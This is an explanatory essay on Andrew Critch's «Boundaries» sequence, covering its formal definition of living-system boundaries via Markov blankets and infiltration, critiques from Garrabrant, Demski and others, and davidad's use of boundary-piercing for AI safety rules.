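# Cell membranes and organism boundaries in Andrew Critch's «Boundaries» sequence

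## What Critch means by a boundary

«Boundaries» is a sequence of four posts that Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, published in the second half of 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Critch writes about the layers that separate living things from their surroundings, such as a cell's membrane or a person's skin, and about what he argues theories of rational behaviour have left out.

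Those theories usually start from preferences. Utility theory describes an agent by giving each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and game theory studies several such agents whose choices affect one another. This description doesn't specify which part of the world the agent is, so the same equations could apply to a person, a firm or a whole country. Critch opened the sequence in July 2022 by claiming that living systems need boundaries and work to maintain them, and that most formal accounts of rational agents miss this. He made an exception for a small amount of recent research on embedded agency, which treats agents as parts of the world they act in.

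In the index to the *«Boundaries» Sequence*, Critch planned one post on each of four topics: a missing idea in the foundations of game theory, problems he thought he saw in effective altruism, gaps in approaches to AI alignment, and implications for existential risk. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources; alignment means making AI systems do what people intend.) He kept the topics apart because he was more confident about some than others and wanted people to be able to debate them separately.

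The published sequence differed slightly from the plan, according to the dated list in Chipmonk (2023), *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*. In Part 1 (26 July 2022) Critch introduced the concept and proposed using it in bargaining theory. In Part 2 (6 August) he argued that effective altruists tend to ignore the boundaries of social systems. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (30 October) contains the mathematical definition, and in *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (14 December) he redescribed a group of alignment problems in terms of boundaries. He stopped there, undecided about what to write next, and the list has no post for the fourth topic. Chipmonk is the pen name of Chris Lakin, who took up the idea in 2023.

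### Six examples

Critch gave six examples of boundaries: a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard, a digital firewall around a local network, a sustained separation between two social groups, and a national border. Each has an inside and an outside, and most of what passes between them has to go through something in the middle. For example, data from the internet reaches an office's computers through the firewall. In a March 2023 passage that Chipmonk reproduces, Critch described a boundary as an approximate causal separation of regions, in physical space or in an abstract space such as cyberspace. The separation is approximate because all six boundaries leak. Smugglers cross borders, and X-rays go through skin. Because the description includes abstract spaces, it covers the firewall and the two social groups, who may have no wall between them.

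By "boundary", Critch means a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment, and whose position is not entirely up to the system's own judgement. He wrote that it could also be called a membrane "in a generalized sense", to make clear from the start that a boundary is more than a social norm. The examples vary in strength. A cell membrane works as a barrier because of its chemistry, whatever anyone thinks of it, while a low garden fence works mostly because the neighbours respect it. But the norm against climbing the fence differs from a rule against whistling in the office, which constrains people without marking off an inside from an outside. The fence norm protects a separation that an outsider could discover without having heard of the norm, by watching who goes in and out of the yard.

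### What a cell membrane does

The cell membrane is the model for the other five. It is a double layer of fatty molecules that encloses the cell, and it is selectively permeable, letting some substances through but not others. *Roles of Cross-Membrane Transport and Signaling in the Maintenance of Cellular Homeostasis* also describes the proteins embedded in it. Channels help regulate the passage of ions and other molecules. Other proteins let the cell sense its surroundings, with receptors passing on signals from outside and adhesion proteins allowing the cell to gauge how stiff those surroundings are.

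What a cell's membrane admits can depend on what the cell needs. Alberts, Johnson and Lewis (2002), in *Transport into the Cell from the Plasma Membrane*, give the example of cholesterol, which travels in the blood in particles called LDL. A cell that is short of cholesterol makes LDL receptors and inserts them into its surface. The receptors collect in small pits, which pinch off inwards and carry the particles with them. Once the cell has too much free cholesterol, it stops making the receptors. People who inherit defective genes for the receptors have very high blood cholesterol, and many die early of heart attacks.

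The cell membrane also turns over constantly. A macrophage, a white blood cell that swallows microbes and dead cells, takes in about 3% of its cell membrane every minute, equivalent to the whole membrane in about half an hour, and returns the same amount to the surface. Alberts and colleagues put the figure for fibroblasts at 1% a minute. According to *Lysosomes in Cancer*, a torn cell membrane starts to reseal within seconds, partly because small sacs from inside the cell fuse with it and form a patch.

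Much of what a cell membrane does is let things through. The cell's condition helps determine what passes, and the membrane lasts only because the cell keeps remaking it, so a wall is a poor picture of it. Critch's longer definition, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, allows for this. It describes a living system as a part of the world whose boundary approximately separates its inside from everything else, and whose boundary and inside together make decisions that keep this arrangement going.

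"Living system" is a deliberately broad term that covers cells, people, groups and states. Critch preferred it to "agent" because many of the things he had in mind do not behave much like agents. His examples include a person who does not pursue goals in a very organised way and a country whose government is divided against itself. It would be hard to write down a utility function for either, but the person still has a skin and the country still has a border. This breadth is a real advantage over a theory that begins with preferences, but it also means that the definition has to use "decision" in a minimal sense, since a cell that stops making LDL receptors has to count as having decided something.

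### Boundary or membrane

Lakin thinks that Critch chose the wrong word. In *“Membranes” is better terminology than “boundaries” alone*, Lakin (2023) reported that listeners kept getting confused, and that he had lost an entire December to the same confusion. In everyday talk, a person who objects that being yelled at crosses their boundaries is stating a preference about how others should treat them, which is not the technical idea. The word also covers lines that nobody has to maintain, such as the boundary between two similar concepts or between two countries on a map. Lakin wanted a term only for cases like a bacterium's cell membrane, which the bacterium has to maintain or die. He conceded that "membrane" does not readily suggest anything nonphysical.

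Critch considered calling the sequence "membranes" but kept "boundaries" because it brings social norms to mind. In a comment on Lakin's post, he agreed that the confusion is real and said that he often uses "membrane", "information barrier" or "causal separation" instead when it comes up. But he thought that LessWrong readers, and effective altruists in particular, underrated how often norms have to do with boundaries. He hoped to replace the idea that norms are boundaries with the more careful idea that norms often govern when and how people may cross boundaries.

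Another commenter pointed out that the distinction between the two senses can blur. Someone who threatens to retaliate against anyone who crosses a social line is defending it, much as a state defends a border. Someone replied with an example of why drawing and defending a line still isn't enough to make it a boundary. I could draw a line around you and shoot anyone who tried to talk to you, but I would still have no natural control over whom you talk to, and you would probably fight back.

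Most of this disagreement is about how to teach the idea, but one substantive question is whether a boundary has to maintain itself. Lakin thinks it does, which is why he could not find the membrane in "work/life balance", one of the topics of Part 2. Critch's own wording supports both answers. The claims about living systems depend on the stricter definition in Part 3a, which requires a system that perpetuates itself. The summary of March 2023 mentions only causal separation, so a mountain range between two valleys would satisfy it but not the definition.

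### Information and Markov blankets

Critch used standard ideas from probability to say exactly how well a boundary separates two regions. Suppose Ana works in a basement without windows, and it rains on half of all days. Each morning a colleague upstairs phones to tell her whether it is raining. The colleague is wrong on one in ten rainy days and one in ten dry days. Ana puts her umbrella by the door when the colleague reports rain, and otherwise leaves it in the cupboard.

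Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one thing by observing another. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether it is raining. If the colleague never made a mistake, a glance at the umbrella would show whether it was raining, and the mutual information between umbrella and weather would be one bit. With one mistake in ten, it falls to about 0.53 bits. If Ana tossed a coin to decide where to put her umbrella, it would be zero.

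Now suppose an observer already knows what the colleague said on the phone. The observer learns nothing more about the weather from seeing the umbrella, because the call was Ana's only information about the weather. The umbrella and the weather are connected only through the call, so statisticians say they are conditionally independent given the call. In symbols, I(umbrella; weather | call) = 0, where the vertical bar means "once we know".

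A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates everything inside from everything outside, so anyone who knows the blanket learns nothing more about one side by looking at the other. Here the call is the blanket. In a fuller version, the blanket would also include the calls Ana makes to people upstairs, since influence runs outward too. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* applies the same scheme to a human being and the environment, with a boundary between them. Each influences itself from one moment to the next.

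Real blankets let some information through. Suppose a drainpipe runs through the basement, and Ana ignores the phone and judges the weather by the sound of the water. Her umbrella now matches the weather every day. An observer who knows what the colleague said can still learn from the umbrella whether the colleague was right, which is about 0.47 bits of information. That number measures how much information gets past the blanket. Critch calls information that gets in this way infiltration, and his formal definition uses the same kind of measure.

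In Part 3b, Critch also uses this measure to argue that boundaries are more fundamental than preferences. He says that different observers can often check a boundary by counting bits of mutual information, whereas they can only infer preferences from behaviour. The counting is easy in the basement example, which specifies the variables and their probabilities. For a person or a state, observers must decide which quantities correspond to the weather, the call and the umbrella, then estimate how they vary together, and two observers might well decide differently. Boundaries are therefore more objective than preferences only to the extent that people can agree on the variables, so Critch's qualifier "often" seems about right.

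### How new the idea was

Others had connected Markov blankets with living things before Critch. In the comments on Part 1, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit said that he generally liked the post but that it seemed to ignore a good deal of academic work. He pointed to the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators, who he said had explained the importance of boundaries for living systems in dozens or even hundreds of papers, and to the field of autopoiesis, the study of systems that produce and maintain themselves. Critch accepted the references and replied that he had meant the concept was missing from utility theory and game theory, not that nobody had ever thought of it. He said the work Kulveit cited had not properly reached those fields or economics.

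Kulveit had already granted that the idea was less common in economics and game theory, so he and Critch disagreed little. The literature supports the rest of Kulveit's claim. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer found over two dozen articles that connect Friston's central principle with autopoiesis and related approaches in cognitive science. While drafting Part 3a, Critch came across a diagram nearly identical to his own in a 2022 book that Friston had co-written. Critch's contribution must lie mainly in the uses he proposed for boundaries, in bargaining and in AI safety, and in the details of his definition.

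He also inherited a difficulty that Friston's school already faced. In January 2022, some months before the sequence began, the philosopher Kathryn Nave argued in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* that organisms, unlike machines, continually destroy and regenerate their boundaries, so a stable Markov blanket cannot be a feature of an organism. The macrophage supports her premise, since it takes in the equivalent of its whole cell membrane every half hour. Whether her conclusion follows depends on what the blanket consists of. A blanket made of particular molecules would be gone within hours, but one made of roles, such as "whatever is at the surface of the cell now", could survive the turnover, much as the phone line to Ana's basement survives a new handset. Critch can define the blanket by roles because he did not require the parts of a living system to be physically distinct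 regions of space. But someone then has to specify, from one moment to the next, which pieces of matter fill the role before any bits can be counted.

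## The formal definition of a boundary

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch defines a living system in four clauses: (a) it is part of the world; (b) its boundary approximately separates its viscera (whatever is inside) from everything else; (c) the boundary has active features that direct influence outward and passive features that direct it inward; and (d) the boundary and viscera together make decisions that perpetuate all four properties. He uses mathematical functions to specify which parts of the world fill each role.

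### Dividing up the world

Critch starts with the complete state of the world at one moment, which he calls W. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. Since the next state depends only on the present one, the history of the world is a Markov chain, and someone who knew the present completely would learn nothing more about the future by studying the past. Critch knows that this picture leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, but he doesn't think either omission makes the idea useless.

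Four variables then divide W, and together they must cover all of it without overlap. V is the state of the viscera and E is the state of the environment. The other two, A and P, make up the boundary. The viscera mainly control the active boundary, A, which can be read as the system's actions. The environment mainly controls the passive boundary, P, which can be read as the system's perceptions. For a person, A might include the position of the hands, and P the light falling on the retina.

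In *Boundaries vs Frames*, the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant distinguishes sorting the world's objects (these atoms are in Canada, those are not) from factoring the world's state into features. Critch divides the world in the second way, and he wanted "boundary" to cover this so that he could talk about social boundaries, which rarely follow the edges of physical objects.

Each variable could affect all four a moment later, which makes sixteen possible arrows. Critch wants four of them to be nearly absent: E to V, E to A, V to E, and V to P. Influence from outside then has to enter through P, and influence from inside has to leave through A. The other twelve arrows can have any strength. For example, P can act on A directly, as in a reflex.

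Two quantities measure how nearly absent the four arrows are. With primes marking the next moment, they are:

infiltration = I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I((P′, E′); V | A, P, E)

Infiltration is the information, in bits, that the environment's current state provides about the next state of the viscera and active boundary, beyond what the current V, A and P already provide. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction. Both formulas cover a single step, and Critch combines the steps by taking an average, a discounted average or a maximum. The choice can make a large difference. If one bit gets in during one step out of a thousand and none during the rest, the average infiltration is 0.001 bits and the maximum is 1 bit. When infiltration and exfiltration are both small, Critch calls the boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because it has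 separate channels for inward and outward influence.

### A toy cell

In a toy model of a cell, V, A, P and E hold one bit each. At every step, a fair coin toss sets E, while P copies the previous value of E, V copies that of P, and A copies that of V, so each toss takes three steps to reach A. Infiltration is zero because P and V determine V′ and A′. Exfiltration is also zero because P′ depends only on E, and E′ is a new toss.

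Now put a hole in the cell. At each step there is a probability of 0.1 that V copies E directly instead of copying P. E and P come from different tosses, so they agree half the time, and V′ matches P on 95% of steps. Binary entropy, H(p), is the uncertainty in bits about a yes-or-no question when the probability of "yes" is p. An observer who doesn't know E has H(0.05) ≈ 0.286 bits of uncertainty about V′. For an observer who does know E, the uncertainty is zero when E and P agree and H(0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits when they differ. Infiltration is the difference that knowing E makes:

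H(0.05) − ½H(0.1) ≈ 0.052 bits

If V copies E directly every time, infiltration is one full bit.

These figures measure information in bits and don't measure harm. The infiltration would be the same whether the coin determined if the cell got slightly warmer or if a toxin destroyed it. The figures also depend on how predictable the environment is. If the coin landed heads 99% of the time, a cell with no barrier, whose V always copies E, would have an infiltration of only about 0.08 bits. If the environment never varied, the infiltration would be zero, whatever the environment was doing to the cell's insides.

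### Decisions that keep their own description true

For clause (d), Critch introduces a decision rule that takes V, A and P and gives probabilities for V′ and A′. E is not an input, so the rule describes the system as responding only to what has already reached it. The rule could be a neural network, a procedure that maximises expected utility, or one that stops at the first acceptable option. For the intact toy cell, the rule is "copy P into V, and V into A".

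The description error of a rule is the gap between its predictions and what the system does. Critch requires only that the error be zero exactly when the two agree, and he gives two examples. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how surprising the system's behaviour would be to someone who relied on the rule. Wasserstein distance measures how far probability would have to move to turn the rule's predictions into the true distribution. On either measure, zero error at all times implies zero infiltration, because if a rule that ignores the environment predicts the system perfectly, knowing the environment can't improve the prediction.

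The link is even closer under the first measure, because the lowest average error of any rule at a given step equals the infiltration at that step. The best rule for the leaky cell has V′ match P 95% of the time, and its error is 0.052 bits. The original rule, that V′ always matches P, has infinite error because it assigns zero probability to something that happens on one step in twenty. Its Wasserstein error is only 0.05, counting the two values of a bit as one unit apart.

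A small error doesn't mean that the system chooses well. Critch stresses that the error measures how well the rule predicts the system, and a cell that reliably poisons itself is easy to predict until it dies. Survival enters the definition because Critch judges a rule over a period, calling it a "good fit" if its combined error over that period is small. This requires that infiltration stay fairly low and that the system's own choices not ruin the rule as a description of what happens later. If a real cell stopped repairing its membrane, its contents would spill out, and soon there would be no cell left for the rule to describe.

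Critch acknowledges that the condition is circular, since the system survives as a decision-maker by making decisions that keep a certain description of its decision-making true. He also defines a counterpart, the situation rule, which predicts P′ and E′ from A, P and E. This rule is accurate when exfiltration is low, and Critch suggests that its continued accuracy could define what it means for a system to have a niche.

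The toy cell passes this test too easily. It keeps copying no matter what happens, so none of its "decisions" could make the rule false. A good fit shows that the system didn't destroy itself, but not that it had to act to keep existing, which was the feature of bacteria that Lakin cared about. Capturing that feature would require comparing what the system did with what would have happened if it had acted differently, and the good-fit condition doesn't include this comparison.

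### Cartesian frames and active inference

Critch describes his formalism as very similar to a version of Garrabrant's Cartesian frames (2020) extended over time. A Cartesian frame represents the world as the joint result of an agent's choice and the state of its environment. Critch further divides the agent into a boundary and viscera.

Friston's theory of active inference is even closer to Critch's definition. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* defines its blanket by missing causal arrows, as Critch does: internal states do not cause sensory states, and external states do not cause active ones. The main difference is that active inference also describes the system as minimising free energy, which roughly means minimising how surprising its perceptions are under its own model of the world. Critch thinks this is a mistake. He argues that many organisms settle for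 good enough instead of optimising, and that the assumption of minimising overlooks how organisms can bargain collectively to save energy and use it for other goals. He also thinks it more likely that organisms exist because they tend to keep themselves functioning as decision-makers than because they avoid surprise.

### Two doubts from Garrabrant

Garrabrant called Part 3a his favourite thing he had read on LessWrong in the past year, and said it had shown him how much the direction of influence matters. But he objected to the split between A and P. He proposed letting them overlap, with A as the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flowing from the viscera, and P as the smallest part that contains all the information flowing from the environment. Critch answered that each feature of the boundary could go to whichever side controls it more, and that the Shapley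 value, a game theory formula for dividing credit for a joint result, could be used to decide which side that is. Garrabrant conceded that he had been responding to an old draft, but he still expected some features to look as if both sides controlled them, or neither.

Critch's answer works for the LDL receptor. The cell controls whether the receptor is on its surface, so that feature belongs to A, while the contents of the blood largely determine whether a particle is attached to the receptor, so that feature belongs to P. The shape of a cell squeezed from both sides is harder to assign to A or P.

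The split is worth keeping because without it the definition misses some kinds of interference. Lakin's plain-language version, *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, treats the boundary as one piece, which the environment is free to influence. If I grab your hand and press a button with it, I have only influenced your boundary on Lakin's version, but on Critch's version your hand is part of A, so the grab counts as infiltration.

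Garrabrant's second doubt was about Critch's model of time, in which the whole world moves forward in steps and shares a single "now". Garrabrant avoids models like this, and in *Boundaries vs Frames* he predicted that a better theory of time would also change our theory of boundaries. He was partly concerned about organisms made of information, such as memes and algorithms, which he expects to become more powerful relative to physical ones. If an algorithm runs on several computers at different times, there is no obvious single moment at which to read off its V. Garrabrant admitted that his objection was not very practical advice, and that saying something interesting about boundaries with a simple notion of time was better than saying nothing. The simple notion seems good enough at least for cells and people.

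### Boundaries that move

Two other alignment researchers raised a more serious objection, which Sam Eisenstat devised and Abram Demski publicised. Lakin summarises a version in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*. Suppose your model's variables are physical properties of small regions of space and time. The model contains a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions, depending on a stimulus. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of these variables. If it encloses both possible paths, it also encloses some empty air. If it encloses only the regions certain to contain the grasshopper, the grasshopper leaves it at the first hop. Waiting to see which way the grasshopper goes doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the whole model, including every possible path. You could build a model with variables for the grasshopper itself, wherever it is, but then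 you would have already identified the agent before drawing any blanket.

John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, replied that this objection applies only to blankets that consist of particular nodes in a network. In general, a blanket can be any random variable that makes the two sides independent, such as the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the skin is. Wentworth didn't claim to fully explain how to handle things that move, but Demski accepted the point and withdrew the claim that agent boundaries are not Markov blankets.

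Critch's definition already has the flexibility that Wentworth asked for. V, A, P and E are functions of the entire state of the world, so a function could first locate the grasshopper and then return the state of its surface. Demski was still worried about causation. In a model made of small regions, it is clear which regions affect which. "Skin temperature, wherever the skin is" depends on a huge number of regions, and the causal arrows between them don't automatically determine which arrows it should have. Critch needs these arrows to distinguish input from output. One commenter suggested building a second, higher-level causal model in which interventions on the grasshopper's variables correspond to interventions on the regions. This seems like the right kind of answer, but the commenter only sketched it.

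The turnover objection has much the same structure, but it concerns molecules instead of locations. Nave also drew from it the stronger conclusion that even a model of an organism shouldn't include stable blankets if it is meant to capture what the organism needs to exist. A model that takes the cell membrane for granted does leave out the work of rebuilding it. Critch tries to include that work with clause (d), but as the toy cell shows, he only partly succeeds.

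The drawback of allowing any function is that Critch's formulas can only score a boundary once somebody has chosen the functions. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. They argue that the mathematics supports only Pearl blankets, and that Friston blankets need further assumptions. Critch wants boundaries that different observers can check, so he needs something close to a Friston blanket.

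### Looking for boundaries in data

An algorithm might make that choice instead. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents one that labels each observed element as internal, boundary or external and lets the labels change over time. An element can't go from internal to external without first being part of the boundary. Beck and Ramstead trained the algorithm on 200 simulated flames burning along a fuse. In the solutions that fitted best, the flame was the object and the front and back of the burning zone were its boundary. These labels moved along the stationary fuse, so the method can follow an object that moves and replaces all its material.

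The algorithm does not always find the boundaries a biologist would pick. In a Newton's cradle, the desk toy with swinging steel balls, it usually labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment. The second most common labelling made the still balls the boundary between a ball on the left and a ball on the right. In a simulated cell, the algorithm identified the cell membrane and the nucleus as separate objects. Beck and Ramstead had hoped for this, but Critch would need the membrane to be labelled as the boundary of the cell. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) says that the algorithm finds whichever blanket the data most strongly support, with no guidance about what that blanket should "mean" or "do".

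*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (Zarncke, 2025) describes a program that tries to find agents in unlabelled data, and lists Critch's sequence as related work. The program groups variables that share a lot of information, tests whether each group has a blanket, allowing for a small leak, and then sorts the variables into sensory, active, internal and external. In tests on simple simulated machines, it soon merged agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted. It also merged agents that behaved identically, such as solar panels in different places responding to the same sun. This is a problem for using boundaries to study bargaining, because the parties to a bargain interact by definition. Zarncke says the method doesn't yet find agents in real-world data.

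Zarncke's condition for a blanket is also weaker than Critch's in one respect. It requires the next internal and external states to be independent, given the agent's present state. The toy cell with no barrier has a full bit of infiltration, but it would meet this condition because its next internal state copies the old toss and the next external state is a new toss.

*An Informal Definition of Goals for Embedded Agents*, a very short post from March 2026, makes lighter use of Critch's work. It divides the world into an agent, the external world and the dynamics between them. It defines the agent's goals as events that are likely according to the agent's model of itself, but only if the agent acts to bring them about. A footnote cites Critch as one of two mathematical treatments of such divisions, but the post doesn't use infiltration or the decision rule.

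The most careful measurements come from outside this circle, in a test of Friston's theory. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, simulated two reacting chemicals that form spots, which grow, divide, compete for material and die. Across some 96,000 observations, the concentration inside a spot shared 0.075 nats of information with the concentration just outside (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Conditioning on a good blanket should bring this close to zero. Conditioning on the flow of chemicals across the spot's edge raised it to 0.130. The flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so once you know the flow, you can infer more about one side from the other. Conditioning on the concentrations at the edge instead removed only about a fifth of the dependence.

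A thick band around the spot did work. Once the band was about as wide as the spot's radius, the inside carried almost no information about what lay beyond the band. But Pearson then drew disks of the same size in the gaps between spots, where there was no organism, and a thinner band was enough to screen those. In a medium where influence travels only by diffusion, a thick enough band is a good blanket for nearly any region.

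These figures do not measure infiltration, because Pearson compared inside and outside at the same instant, whereas infiltration is measured from one moment to the next and also conditions on the state of the viscera. Still, if low leakage is as common as the empty disks suggest, Critch's clauses (b) and (c) will pick out patches of empty fluid as well as organisms, and clause (d) will have to distinguish them.

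## When crossing a boundary counts as a violation

Living things often open their boundaries to each other, so a rule against every crossing would be useless. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch illustrates the difference between a crossing and a violation with two paramecia, single-celled organisms named Alex and Bailey. Each has a decision rule, which describes how it responds to whatever has reached its surface. Alex's rule leads it to open up and exchange DNA. If Bailey's rule keeps operating and leads Bailey to open up too, DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. If Alex forced its way in, the DNA might end up in the same place, but the crossing would be a violation because Bailey's rule would no longer describe what was happening to Bailey.

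Psychotherapists make a similar distinction but use a different test. *Misuses and Misunderstandings of Boundary Theory in Clinical and Regulatory Settings* contrasts boundary crossings, which lead to productive work in therapy, with boundary violations, which harm patients and exploit their vulnerable position. Critch's test doesn't depend on harm, so it can be applied without knowing what is good for a paramecium. But the test has trouble with deception. If Alex faked the chemical signal that normally makes Bailey open up, Alex would get in even though Bailey's rule still controlled the opening.

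### Viruses and nutrients

A commenter on Lakin (2024), *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, wrote that viruses generally don't break through the cell membrane. The cell lets them in, "albeit against their better judgement". But the cell also lets in nutrients, and the commenter couldn't distinguish the two cases without referring to preferences. This matters because Critch wanted boundaries to be more fundamental than preferences. If a virus's entry counts as a violation only because it goes against the cell's preferences, then preferences are more fundamental.

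In the same thread, David Dalrymple (known as davidad), an AI safety researcher who wants to use boundaries in safety rules for AI, gave a general definition of piercing a boundary. It compares two models of a system and its surroundings, which have the same variables for the inside, the boundary and the environment. The first model lets the environment influence the inside only through the normal channels, such as the senses, while the second lets any variable affect any other. To pierce the boundary is to make the first model predict worse, relative to the second, than it would have otherwise.

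In the leaky toy cell, infiltration is the gap between the two models, which is 0.052 bits. If someone widens the hole until the barrier is gone, infiltration rises to one bit, and that person is responsible for the increase of about 0.95 bits. Making a second hole after that adds no infiltration, because the barrier is already gone.

Davidad didn't apply his definition to the virus, but it suggests that the virus pierces the cell's boundary while the nutrient doesn't. A model of a healthy cell can predict roughly what happens after an LDL particle brings in cholesterol. If a virus comes in by a similar route, the cell starts making copies of it, which the model doesn't predict. A model that could also use the virus's contents would do much better. Davidad seems to want viruses to count as violations, at least for people. According to a summary of his plan quoted in Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes»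 and AI safety compilation*, protecting boundaries could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which takes place inside the Markov blanket.

The answer depends on leaving detail out of the first model, though. Critch's variables describe the world completely, so a virus attached to a receptor would be part of the passive boundary, along with its genes. A detailed enough rule could then predict the infection without using information about the environment. Infiltration would be zero, and the virus would count as something the cell lets in. To count the infection as a violation, someone has to choose a coarser model and decide that it should describe healthy cells. That choice needn't mention the cell's preferences, but it does rely on a judgement about what is normal. Abnormal events aren't always harmful, since a new drug that saved the cell might also make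 the model's predictions worse.

### Davidad's verdicts

Davidad gave his definition in reply to a commenter who had listed things one person might do to another and asked which of them pierce a membrane. He thought distracting someone by talking probably doesn't. He saw no fundamental difference between sound and touch, and judged an influence by whether it arrives in the usual way through the senses. A sound that causes physical damage would pierce the boundary. Giving people free food that they would have bought anyway probably wouldn't, as long as they have the usual control over whether to accept it.

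He wrote that withholding a cure from someone who is dying is "definitely not" a piercing, because failing to help doesn't make things different from how they would have been. Another commenter asked if he was sure even when the disease was about to violate the boundary and the cure would prevent it. His definition supports him, because the disease does the piercing and the person who withholds the cure adds nothing to it.

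Davidad's next two verdicts are harder to reconcile. He said that destroying all of someone's food sources almost surely doesn't pierce the boundary, but that encasing an occupied house in concrete probably does. Either could kill the person without anyone touching them. He justified the second verdict by saying that a model of typical people predicts that they can walk to nearby streets, and the concrete makes this prediction fail. But such a model presumably also predicts that they will find something to eat, and destroying all their food sources would make that prediction fail too.

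Critch's variables give a better reason. If a person's location is part of the active boundary, as the position of a hand is, the concrete directly controls something the person's inside normally controls. A food shortage affects the inside only through what does or doesn't reach the mouth, which is a normal channel.

Davidad added that pouring more concrete around someone who was already effectively imprisoned wouldn't increase the prediction error. An unpleasant consequence, which he didn't mention, is that the definition protects people less when they have less freedom to lose. For example, sealing a bedridden person's house would hardly change any prediction about where that person will be.

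He accepted that his verdict on food leaves a large gap, and said that an AI safety agenda would also need a few positive goals, such as providing food and clean water and keeping the atmosphere hospitable. A commenter on *Protecting agent boundaries* similarly argued that someone could starve you by emptying the local supermarkets, or wipe out humanity by blocking the sun, without doing anything to anyone's boundaries. Lakin agreed that intact boundaries don't guarantee safety, but he thought that emptying the supermarkets probably violates the farmer's boundary and that blocking the sun might be a violation too. The claim about the farmer holds only if property counts as part of a person's boundary.

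If you offer someone a bad trade, knowing they will accept it because of an advert they have just seen, davidad says you haven't pierced their boundary, because you are exploiting a tendency you did nothing to corrupt. If you showed them the advert yourself, his answer is "maybe". An advert that works like ordinary human persuasion leaves the boundary intact, since the model already predicts its effect, while an unprecedented "superstimulus" would pierce it. But he thinks ordinary advertising is already pretty bad, and he calls this a weak point of the concept.

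Manipulation exposes much the same weakness as the faked signal. It usually reaches people through their eyes and ears and works by producing decisions, so the better we understand how people respond to it, the less it counts as a violation. Davidad suggested two remedies. One is to forbid autonomous superhuman AI systems from communicating with people at all, with less capable AI supervisors rejecting any action that could be read as a message. The other is a separate test for deception, but that would require modelling people's mental states as beliefs about the world, which he said was certainly not completely accurate.

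### The surgeon

A strict rule against piercing a boundary would also forbid some things people want. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024) discusses a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. An overzealous protector of boundaries could stop the blade at the skin, and neither patient nor surgeon could do anything about it. The protector would also leave the tumour alone, since it is already inside.

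Davidad used this case to explain his interest in "boundary protocols", Critch's idea of rules for how living systems may open their boundaries to each other. He thought protocols would be strictly better than his own approach if they worked out, but he didn't see how to fill in the mathematics.

The paramecia example suggests a simple protocol of allowing a crossing whenever the receiving side's decision rule leads to it. For surgery, the protocol also has to let an earlier decision govern what happens to the body, because a patient under general anaesthetic isn't deciding anything. Permission also needs limits. In Critch's example, an electrician you let into your home for repairs would still violate a boundary by hacking your broken thermostat to send emails from your account. Lakin noted in the 2023 compilation that consent doesn't always cancel a violation, but he didn't give a rule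 for when it does.

People already handle many of these cases without mathematics. Critch praises the Belmont Report, a statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, as one of the most direct accounts of how a powerful institution should treat people. Its readers know roughly what consent is, but a formal protocol would have to define it.

In April 2024, researchers at a workshop on the mathematics of boundaries were still some way from defining "boundary violation". Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) is an account by a participant who had hoped to debate the term's meaning, but found that people were still using "system" and "dynamics" in different senses and translating the discussion into their own formalisms. A small group proposed definitions of "system", "interface" and "interaction" using category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics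 about how structures fit together. They had not yet agreed on a definition of time, which any account of consent given in advance would need.

### Boundaries that form, merge and fade

Critch described organisms as sometimes doing "funky things like opening up their boundaries". One commenter on Part 3a said this was like remarking that people sometimes do funky things like getting out of their cars. The commenter thought boundaries are so useful for coordination that we have started to treat them as an end in themselves, and that overusing them leads to loneliness. The commenter asked how Critch would describe a baby, who grows inside another person and might not have full boundaries until the age of 10, 15 or 20, and someone who loses agency over years as they die. The commenter also gave the example of two people locked in a tiny closet, who need some way to get along without personal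 space.

Infiltration is a matter of degree, so Critch can describe a boundary that forms or fades slowly. But his formula doesn't give a threshold above which other people must respect the boundary. In a comment on the exchange between Lakin and davidad, Evan Miyazono, who helped organise the workshops on boundaries, raised similar questions, including when a fetus gets its own boundary. He thought preferences might have to settle some of these cases.

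Miyazono also asked whether euthanasia is always a violation if bodily boundaries are based on the continuation of life. Under the paramecium test, it isn't a violation if the person's own decision rule leads to it. But Critch defines a living system as one whose decisions keep it going, and a decision to die ends it. His definition of a living system therefore can't explain why we should respect that decision, even though his account of violation implies that we should.

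Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, are a case of merging. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria that ended up inside another cell more than a billion years ago. Asimov Press' *Mitochondria Are Alive* describes how they monitor hormones, heat and other surrounding conditions, use this information to control what the cell does, and help it detect viruses. A mitochondrion still has its own membranes but can no longer live independently, which shows that an organism can lose its independence while keeping a boundary.

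Mitochondria also show that boundaries can be nested, since the cell's viscera are the mitochondrion's environment. Cells routinely break down damaged mitochondria. If every boundary deserved protection, a cell would have to commit violations to maintain itself. Someone has to choose which boundaries matter, because measuring information in bits doesn't determine this.

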